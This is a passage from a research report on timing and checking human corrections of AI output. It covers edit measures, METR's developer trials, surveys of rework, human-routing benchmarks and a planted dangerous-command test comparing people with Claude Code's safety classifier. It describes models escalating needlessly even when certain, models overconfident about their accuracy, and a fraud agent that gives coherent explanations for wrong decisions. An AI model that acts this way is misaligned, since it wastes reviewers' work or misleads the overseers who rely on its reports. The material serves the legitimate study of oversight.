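Suppose a machine produces "The patient must take two times by day the tablet" and an editor changes it to "The patient must take the tablet twice a day". She moved "the tablet", which counts as one edit. She also replaced "two" with "twice" and "times" with "a", and deleted "by". That makes 4 edits for the 9 words in the corrected sentence, an HTER of 44%.

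If the machine drops the "not" from "The patient must not take ibuprofen after the operation", restoring it takes one edit for 9 words, an HTER of 11%, although this error is far more dangerous than the clumsy phrasing. If the editor misses the omission, the HTER is 0%, the same as for a perfect translation.

HTER also depends on the editor's standards. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators averaged an HTER of 8.0, while experts in language technology scored more than 10 points higher. The paper suggests that the groups saw the task differently, since translators tend to know and follow established post-editing guidelines. If an organisation replaced translators with language technology experts, its correction rate could double even if the machine's output stayed the same.

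### How well edit counts predict time

If edits predicted time well, an organisation could estimate its reviewing hours from saved drafts without timing anyone. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, tested how closely edit measures correlate with editing time, using 2019 data from five professional translators who each edited 1,047 machine-translated English–Spanish segments. For TER, a word-based edit rate, the correlations for individual translators were only 0.26 to 0.38. Squaring these figures shows that TER accounted for about 7 to 14% of the variation in time.

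Levenshtein distance, a count of changed characters, predicted editing time better than TER did, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.73. Part of this advantage probably comes from segment length. Longer segments take longer to edit and usually contain more changed characters, but TER divides by length and so removes that information. Levenshtein distance correlated much more strongly with keystrokes, at 0.82 to 0.91.

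The same paper also reports timed corrections of language-model output. Claude 3 Sonnet, released in March 2024, answered 200 French accounting questions without reference material. Four accounting experts each corrected all 200 answers with the reference text in front of them, giving 800 timed edits. Editing time had a correlation of 0.42 with TER and 0.68 with the character count.

Devatine and Abraham's own measure borrows from file compression. It counts how many extra phrases a compression program needs to encode the edited text when it already has the original. A moved paragraph adds very little, since the program can point back to the earlier copy. This measure correlated with time at 0.71, and at 0.81 when the program also had the reference text. The increase makes sense if the experts pasted passages from the reference, because pasting a paragraph takes seconds but changes hundreds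 of characters. (As in the dietary study by Liu and colleagues, the times largely leave out the work of finding the right information.)

*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) weights each edit by the thought it probably requires, so a factual correction counts for more than a change of wording. On logs of people revising AI-written suggestions, this measure had a correlation of 0.69 with editing time, compared with 0.59 for the character count. It still leaves more than half of the variation in editing time unexplained. The logs come from a 2022 dataset, so the result may not hold for output from newer models.

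Editors spend some of their time checking sentences that need no edits. HTER doesn't count this time, because it gives a correct sentence a score of zero however long the check took. Vadehra and colleagues had eight professional editors correct 5,789 English sentences, each in its original form and after two grammar tools had processed it. Deciding whether a sentence needed correcting was among the biggest influences on editing time, along with paraphrasing and punctuation changes.

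Differences between people and between texts account for much of the remaining variation in editing time. *QE4PE* (2025) fitted a statistical model to translators' editing times. The model explained 93% of the variation when it included the translator and the segment being edited, and 41% without them. Edit counts may therefore work reasonably well for tracking one stable team over many similar documents, where individual differences average out, but they are a poor way to compare two reviewers or estimate how long a particular case took.

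Measured times also depend on how researchers treat long pauses. *QE4PE* removes pauses of more than five minutes in case the translator had taken a break. Vadehra and colleagues discard corrections that took more than 250 seconds, which removed 334 of the 17,367. Both rules are sensible ways to exclude breaks, but they would also exclude six minutes an editor spent looking up a drug name, and such cases may matter most in oversight work.

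### METR's trial with software developers

Translation studies mostly time the editing itself. They provide weaker evidence on whether using AI saves time overall, because that requires a comparison with the same kind of work done without it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a comparison in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to complete, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

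The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could choose whether to use it. They mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working times, including time spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed the code.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the regression

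$$\log T = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI} + \delta \log \hat{T},$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $\mathrm{AI}$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{T}$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The proportional change in time is $e^{\beta} - 1$. Including the forecast matters because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. A plain comparison of averages gives 34% more time with AI, while the regression gives 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

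The developers had expected the opposite. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the averages look like this:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the task | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers' self-reported times seem sound. On tasks where METR had usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. However, the developers misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

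METR staff also labelled what developers were doing in the recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. On 44 tasks where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. In the example, reviewing and cleaning up would account for just under 11 of the 119 minutes. Removing only that time would still leave 108 minutes, longer than the task would have taken without AI. A manager who tracked only correction time would have recorded five or six minutes an hour and missed the overall slowdown.

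The 9% probably understates the time spent dealing with bad output. Testing and debugging had a separate label, regardless of who wrote the code. So did prompting the AI, which includes asking again after a poor answer. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. One reported spending at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code himself. An organisation that counts corrections only in outputs people keep would miss this kind of work.

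Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the AI's unreliability and the developers' deep knowledge of their projects. They caution that their sample was too small for them to be confident about any single explanation. The study tested experts working on large, mature projects with the tools of early 2025.

People sometimes underestimate the time AI saves. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Freelancers with access to Copilot completed a small, self-contained programming task 56% faster but guessed the gain was about 35%, so no single discount would correct both groups' estimates.

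### What the follow-up changed

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

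METR regards these estimates as unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks in case the coin flip meant doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks for which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured.

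It is hard to establish how much larger the saving is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 20% saving, but it deliberately uses assumptions that favour high savings, to explore what selection effects might be hiding. The follow-up still makes a saving likely, so the 19% slowdown found in early 2025 is a poor guide to what came after.

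Some developers in the second experiment also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on an unrelated task while an AI agent was busy or ran several agents at once. This problem affects any measure of correction time. If two agents run for an hour while one person supervises both, the organisation could record one hour of human work or two. The same difficulty arises for a claims reviewer who opens a second file while the AI looks for documents on the first.

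METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its own staff to estimate their working time from the messages they typed to a coding agent. This method can miscount an agent's messages as a person's, because an agent can start further sessions whose opening messages look as if a person had typed them. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes of this kind.

### Surveys of rework

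Surveys can reach many more people than trials, but they record what people believe about their time. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

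Informal polls are even weaker evidence. In October 2026, employees at the AI company Anthropic estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into them and an individual's speed-up does not equal the company's.

The largest academic survey on extra work covered 32,352 workers in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes the sample as representative and reports that more than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks. This suggests that extra work from AI is common, but the survey doesn't separate correcting AI output from other new work, and its results can't be converted into minutes per case.

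Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. In their online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Quartz's *'You’ve been workslopped'* reports that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with, at a cost of about $186 per worker per month. Respondents were judging work sent by colleagues, so the two hours may include working out what the sender meant or asking for a new version. This differs from the work of an overseer whose regular job is checking AI outputs.

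Software vendors' surveys deserve more caution, since a vendor may benefit from the problem it describes. Zapier, which sells workplace automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 US users of AI at large companies. *'AI workslop'* (Knowles, 2026) reports that they spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising, correcting or redoing AI output, though 92% said AI had made them more productive. The average combines small edits with complete redos. Another survey, by the CV-building service Zety, found that two-thirds of workers spent "up to 6 hours or more" a week on such corrections, as HR Dive reported, but that phrase could mean any number of hours.

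Some surveys subtract rework from the time people say they save. One, reported in Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review and revise*, puts the loss at 37%. But subtracting estimated rework doesn't correct an error in the original estimate of time saved. The developers in METR's study believed they had saved 20% of their time. Subtracting 37% of that saving would leave about 13%, but they had taken 19% longer.

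### Whether the corrected work is right

A careful time study can establish how long correction takes and, with a comparison group, whether using AI takes more time than it saves. Most of these studies measure only indirectly, or not at all, whether errors remain after correction. METR's trial had one indirect check, because a colleague typically reviewed the code before a project accepted it. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on further changes when they had been allowed to use AI and 9 minutes when they hadn't. The difference could be due to chance, and Becker and colleagues judged the quality of the code to be similar. But those minutes reflect only the faults that a colleague noticed. In the follow-up, some developers said that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI.

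*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment with at most 35 participants, in which people worked faster with language-model tools but were slower afterwards at tasks that required understanding the code, such as finding bugs. A study that timed only the writing would have recorded the time saved and missed the later slowdown.

Adding a quality score helps only if people agree on the right answer. Vadehra and colleagues scored their editors' work against the official answers for two grammar tests. On one test, the output of the grammar tool GECToR scored 64.9 before professional editing and 51.6 afterwards. The editors had found more of the errors in the official answers, but they had also made many changes that those answers didn't contain, which the score penalises heavily. Vadehra and colleagues attribute this to legitimate differences in wording.

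The other test shows how much such scores depend on who wrote the official answers. When ten people corrected its sentences independently, the two who had written those answers each scored 98.6, and the other eight scored between 47 and 56.

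## Benchmark tests of routing to humans

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an answer key, so researchers can identify all of the AI's wrong outputs, including those no person would have seen, and count the missed exceptions directly. The insurer in the earlier example, by contrast, would have to audit hundreds of unreviewed claims to estimate its routing recall, and the estimate could still be off by more than ten points.

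They can also try many routing rules on the same outputs. If the AI finishes its work before the routing decision, the confidence threshold affects who sees an output but not the output itself, so one run is enough to test every threshold. This doesn't work for agents that stop mid-task to ask a question, like the coding agents that Trinh and colleagues tested, because the answer changes what the agent does next.

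### Risk–coverage curves and AUROC

A risk–coverage curve plots the share of wrong outputs among the cases left to the AI against coverage. The insurer's AI got 10% of all claims wrong, so its curve is at 10% when coverage is 100%. At 80% coverage, 30 of the 800 claims left to the AI were wrong, so the curve falls to 3.75%. The curve would stay at 10% if the routing signal were no better than chance, and would reach zero at 90% coverage if the signal were perfect, because the 100 claims the AI got wrong would be the ones sent to people.

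The height of the curve depends on how accurate the AI is as well as on how well the signal sorts its outputs. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the sorting. Pick one right output and one wrong output at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score $s$, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).$$

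Random sorting gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. For example, an AI that is 99% confident in every right output and 98% confident in every wrong one is far too confident in its errors, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 98.5% would route every case correctly.

AUROC also allows routing signals to be compared with human reviewers. If the scores of right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ is the sensitivity from signal detection theory and $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of the standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The able but reluctant reviewer, with a sensitivity of 2, would have an AUROC of 0.92, and the reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.5 would have an AUROC of 0.64.

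### Sixteen AI systems on hospital audits

In September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, published results for 16 AI systems on 750 hospital audits of the kind described earlier. They used each system's stated confidence as the signal for routing cases to humans. Each system had to answer yes, no, "indeterminate" because the record lacked the data, or "indeterminate" because the evidence was medically ambiguous. An indeterminate answer counted as correct if it matched the answer key, so it was not a request for help.

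The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. They used the first half to choose each system's confidence threshold, seeking the least review that would let the AI and clinicians together reach a reliability target. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the second half. A system passed the 76% target only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

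A threshold that looks just good enough on the first half often does so by chance, so the researchers required 5 extra points of reliability when choosing one. Across all 16 systems and 31 targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen this way passed on the second half, compared with 46% of those chosen without the extra points.

The table shows seven of the systems. Accuracy, AUROC and the error share come from the first half of the cases, and the review share comes from the second.

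| System | Accuracy without review | AUROC | Wrong among its most confident half | Share sent to people for the 76% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 16.9% | 22.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 17.2% | 10.9% (failed) |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 20.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 16.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 25.5% | 100% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 20.2% | 61.9% |
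| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 20.2% | 33.9% |

Accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated across the 16 systems, with a correlation of −0.12. Qwen-3.7-Plus had one of the lowest accuracies and the highest AUROC. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.58 to 0.40. All the accuracies also lay within ten points of one another. Accuracy is a poor guide to routing quality among systems this similar, but the two could still be linked over a wider range of accuracies.

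None of the systems sorted its verdicts well. The median AUROC was 0.65, about the level of the reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.5. On the second half, "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time and "no" verdicts 66%, but the average stated confidence was 89% for both.

A cruder rule, which sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician and applied a confidence threshold only to the rest, did about as well as confidence alone. Averaged over all the targets, it sent 48.9% of cases to people, compared with 53.0% for the ordinary threshold, because indeterminate verdicts were right only about half the time. Chatrath and colleagues had expected the rule to waste clinicians' time, since an indeterminate verdict can be right. A hospital using such a rule would need to keep checking how often its indeterminate verdicts were right.

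### Why review shares at one target mislead

Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) are the two models with nearly equal accuracy from the earlier comparison, in which GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Chatrath and colleagues chose this pair because their accuracies matched on the first half of the cases while their routing quality differed, so some of the contrast is probably luck. With 375 cases, chance can shift each AUROC by about 0.06 in either direction, and the two models' AUROCs differ by 0.08.

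On the second half, the accuracies no longer matched. The published results imply that Sonnet 5 was right in about 75% of those cases and GPT-5.4 in about 69%. One can also work out what the routing achieved there:

| Second half, 375 cases | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 93 | 115 |
| Cases sent to clinicians | 111 | 147 |
| Wrong verdicts sent to clinicians | 50 | 65 |
| Wrong verdicts left to the AI | 43 | 50 |
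| Routing recall | 54% | 57% |
| Routing precision | 45% | 44% |

Sending the same number of cases for review at random would have found 30% of Sonnet 5's errors and 39% of GPT-5.4's. Both signals were therefore useful, Sonnet 5's more so, but each left more than four in ten errors unreviewed. A hospital couldn't tell this from the review shares and pass marks alone.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, sent the fewest cases to people and was the only system to fail. Its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. It would still have failed if clinicians had got all of their cases right, because they handled only 10.9% of the total and the AI's errors in the other 89.1% would have remained. To pass, it would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points on the first half, which would have raised the share of cases sent for review to 32%.

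Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro passed only because its rule sent every case to a clinician. The model gave only five different confidence values, which left few thresholds to choose from, and none short of full review met the required standard on the first half. Yet a threshold that the researchers had selected for a lower target, which sent 33.6% of cases to people, reached a lower bound of 80.8% on the second half and would have passed easily. Only the test results could have revealed this, and using them to choose a threshold would have defeated the purpose of the test.

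The same coarseness explains why Qwen-3.7-Plus needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax-M3, even though it was equally accurate and sorted its verdicts better. The nearest threshold available to it overshot the target, giving a reliability of 87.4%. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

### Clinicians who never reviewed a case

No clinician reviewed the routed cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of them would end with the right verdict, regardless of which cases were routed. For Sonnet 5, 61 of the 111 routed verdicts were already right, so reaching 90% would require clinicians to correct about 39 of the 50 wrong ones, a detection rate of 78%, without changing any of the right ones. Real reviewers may not manage that, since the physicians Schlicker and colleagues tested were right less often than the AI they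 worked with.

The researchers repeated the whole procedure with other assumptions. These are the shares of cases sent to people for the 76% target:

| Assumed review success | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Systems sending every case to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 9 of 16 |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 2 of 16 |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 1 of 16 |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 1 of 16 |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 0 of 16 |

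The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is 27 points with the weakest reviewers and under 2 points with perfect ones. GPT-5.4 seemed to need a third more work, but that difference depends as much on the imagined clinicians as on the two models. At 80%, more than half of the systems would save clinicians no work.

At the threshold already chosen, review success had to be at least 67.7% for Sonnet 5 to pass and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. To reach these levels, clinicians would need to correct roughly 29% of Sonnet 5's routed errors and 56% of GPT-5.4's. Before relying on the benchmark, a hospital could plant errors to check whether its clinicians meet such a requirement.

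The 76% target is low, since a system that just meets it gets about a quarter of its audits wrong. Sonnet 5 came within one percentage point of the target on the second half without any review. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people. Under the main assumption, reviewers had a 90% success rate and the AI's most confident verdicts were less reliable than that, so no system could exceed 90% accuracy.

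The review share also depends on what counts as an error. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent's investigation had a serious fault, whether or not it reached the right verdict. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the review share for the 76% target rose to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4, and two more Gemini models had to send every case to people.

### Models that decide for themselves when to ask

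In the hospital audits, the researchers set the threshold. An agent can also decide for itself whether to act or ask a person. *Act or Escalate?*, published in April 2026, tested how eight language models make that choice. The models predicted outcomes taken from real records: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person.

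A model may ask often because it is cautious or because it doubts its own prediction. To separate the two, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models a hint about how predictable each case was, such as the fact that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had got their loan. They then plotted how often each model asked at different levels of accuracy and fitted a straight line. They call the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold.

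The prompts in this part of the test didn't say how much worse an error was than asking a human, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But the escalation rule sets the threshold at $1 - 1/R$ when an error is $R$ times as bad as asking, so we can work out the value of $R$ that would justify each model's behaviour.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
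| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times the cost of asking |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold can exceed 100% because it is calculated from the straight line. According to that line, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B would still route cases to a person more than half the time at a known 100% probability that the prediction was right.

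An organisation that replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would see far fewer escalations, even though its own costs hadn't changed and the two models come from the same family. Larger models didn't consistently escalate less, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints. To infer a model's estimate of its own accuracy, they found the accuracy at which it had escalated as often with hints as it now did without them. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy was 75% to 80%. The individual estimates are rough because several models' escalation rates fluctuated as accuracy rose instead of falling steadily.

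Averages can also hide large errors that cancel out. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. It would have sent people many loan decisions that it could have made correctly, and failed to send them toxic comments that it was misclassifying.

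Telling the models about costs helped some of them. In the next test, the prompt could state that a wrong action cost four times as much as asking, which makes the right threshold 75%. The table shows how often two models made the better choice between acting and asking:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
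| Hint, costs and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For the Qwen model, neither the costs nor the reasoning made much difference alone, but together they added almost 17 points. GPT-5-mini improved with either one, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't allow users to switch its reasoning off completely. The results with longer reasoning are less precise because they come from 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

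Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, appeared to solve the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the smaller Qwen model to write out the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which its training had not included.

But the hint supplied the hardest part of the calculation, the chance of being right. Without it, accuracy on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the chance of being right, usually putting it between 75% and 85%. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, so that the exact figure mattered, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The model had learned to use a reliable routing signal, which most organisations don't have.

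Most of the eight models were small or old, though the Qwen model was large, at 397 billion parameters. The thresholds in the table are therefore no guide to current systems. The lack of any pattern across models is more likely to hold, and is a good reason to retest escalation whenever a new model replaces an old one.

### A learned router for content moderation

A routing signal can combine several measures. In a January 2026 study, Bachar and colleagues, most of them at the advertising technology company Zefr, trained a second model to predict an AI moderator's errors from the probabilities the moderator assigned to the possible answers, its stated confidence, and flags for thin evidence or unclear guidelines. They compared this learned router with simpler signals, such as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers.

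The clearest gains came on English texts that might contain hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. For the model GPT-4o-mini, AUROC rose from 0.84 with the probability gap to 0.93 with the learned router. The test had 900 items, and the AI got 150 of them wrong. The published scores imply the following counts:

| Routing signal | Items sent to people | Errors among them | Recall | Precision |
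|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 331 | 117 | 78% | 35% |
| Learned router | 148 | 105 | 70% | 71% |

The learned router cut the number of reviews by 55% but let 12 more errors through. That would be a good trade for many platforms, but a report of the workload alone would leave out the additional errors.

The reported savings are harder to accept. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of trusting every output at $127, or about 85 cents per error, and priced each review at 64% of the cost of an error, or about 54 cents. With the learned router, 45 missed errors would cost $38 and 148 reviews would cost $80, for a total of $118, but they report $38. Their formula counts the benefit of catching errors twice, because it subtracts the cost of every caught error from a total that already excludes those errors.

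Counted once, the saving over no review is about $9 instead of $89. The learned router is still better than the probability gap, which would cost $207 and so do worse than no review. At these prices, review saves money only if more than 64% of the items sent to people are wrong, and the learned router's precision of 71% is barely above that. The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error they receive.

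The gains were less consistent on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For three of the nine models tested, the learned router cost at least as much as the probability gap, even by the study's own formula. For Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, reviews fell from 90 to 20 and the reported cost fell from $51 to $40. But the AI made 45 errors in that test, so 20 reviews could have caught at most 44% of them. The signal also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.75 to 0.68.

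Bachar and colleagues also tried asking the AI to reason step by step before answering. This made the AI more confident, but its confidence became a less accurate guide to whether the answer was right, so they left step-by-step reasoning out of the reported results. The reasoning that helped GPT-5-mini decide when to ask may therefore not help in other tasks, though the moderation study tested only older models.

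### Handing distressed bank customers to staff

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that the British bank NatWest built for people reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments. The agent asks questions, decides what kind of case it is and directs the customer to a specialist team. A second AI component checks whether the chat should end and the customer should move to another channel, such as a direct phone line to staff, for example because the customer wants to stop or shows signs of being vulnerable.

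Precision and recall for these handoffs were both above 90% in every key situation tested. However, the test relied on a set of trigger phrases, and a customer who asks for a human in plain words is easy to recognise. The scores don't show whether the agent would notice a frightened customer who is being coached by a scammer over the phone and may not ask for a human.

About 3,000 simulated cases tested how accurately the agent chose a specialist team, with a language model playing the customer based on real phone transcripts and case records. With GPT-5, the agent's classification accuracy was 30.6% higher than that of the automated phone menu it was meant to replace. When the bank's experts played the customers, the average improvement was 16.0%. This difference suggests caution about the higher number, but it isn't a clean measure of how much easier simulated customers are, because the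 two tests may have used different versions of the agent.

Atreya and colleagues also used a language model to grade the conversations. Its ratings agreed with those of human experts 79% to 92% of the time for qualities such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time for empathy and frustration. A bank would therefore need people to judge whether distressed customers reach a person in time. They describe the agent as deployed but report no results from real customers.

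### From benchmark to live work

Precision can fall sharply when the mix of cases changes, even if the AI behaves as it did in the test. Suppose half of the test chats need a handoff, and the agent recognises 90% of them while wrongly handing off 10% of the others, which gives it a precision of 90%. If only 5% of real chats need a handoff, then in every 1,000 chats the agent will hand off 45 correctly and 95 needlessly, and its precision will be 32%. Recall stays at 90%, but staff receive about twice as many unnecessary cases as necessary ones. Bachar and colleagues fixed the number of errors in their test sets in advance, so their precision and review shares would also shift on a platform with a different error rate.

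Simulated data can contain clues that real data lacks. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* used PaySim, a set of 6.4 million simulated mobile payments, and its first fraud classifier scored 0.998 out of 1 on average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks fraud above honest payments. The score was inflated because the classifier had learned a quirk of the simulator. The change in the sender's balance matched the payment almost exactly in 99.45% of simulated frauds, compared with 21.3% of honest payments. The study then dropped the balance fields that revealed this quirk. A routing rule tuned on the original data would have looked almost perfect but might have failed on real fraud.

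The same study shows why written reasons are a poor substitute for an answer key. Its AI agent was right in 65.0% of the 60 cases it investigated, while applying a threshold to the classifier's score was right in 71.7%. In most cases where the two disagreed, the agent had replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent explanation each time. In live work, a reviewer would have no answer key and would see only the explanation.

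A benchmark result also applies only to the version tested. Chatrath and colleagues recommend running the cases again after any important change to the model, its tools or the kinds of cases it handles. If only the target or the assumed review success changes, the organisation can recalculate from the saved runs. The researchers leave open how to monitor a system in use and how to decide when it has drifted far enough to need a new test.

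No benchmark described here measured what happens after a case reaches a person. The hospital study assumed review success, *Act or Escalate?* treated the human's answer as right by definition, the moderation study assumed perfect correction, and the bank's test stopped at the handoff. An organisation can use such a test to reject a poor routing signal or to compare two models on its own cases. To estimate how many errors will remain, it also needs a detection rate from real reviewers working at their normal pace.

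## Experiments with planted errors

The hospital benchmark had to rely on an assumption about what share of the routed errors clinicians would catch. Experiments with planted errors measure that share directly. Researchers mix outputs they know are wrong with outputs they know are right and show them to reviewers who don't know which are which.

Some studies plant a single error in a session that otherwise looks normal. This is close to real work, but each participant supplies only one result, so the study needs hundreds of people. Other studies give each reviewer a batch in which a third or half of the outputs are wrong. This requires fewer people but makes errors far more common than they usually are.

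### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In "auto mode", a separate AI classifier reviews the riskier actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

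The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, with a 95% interval from 11.6% to 15.8%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only the tester or only the classifier blocked, and the other counts follow from those:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
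| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If one of these testers had checked every command the classifier allowed, the number of blocked commands would have risen only from 937 to 943. People are a poor backup for an automatic check if they tend to miss the same commands.

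Anthropic published the results to make a case for the classifier, in an announcement that auto mode would become the default a week later for new sessions on several plans. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' programming experience. It also omits how many safe prompts the testers rejected, so readers can't tell poor judgement from reluctance to object. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, so it wasn't simply blocking everything.

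The test conditions could have raised or lowered the human result. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, so approving a strange command was less reckless than it would be on a company's live database. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a rough guide to how developers protect their own work, though the effect of the test conditions would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

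Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifier beats a careful person. The earlier article calls it "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action, and the announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The 89% applies only to plainly dangerous commands. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed far more, which they attribute to the different workload.

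### Approval fatigue

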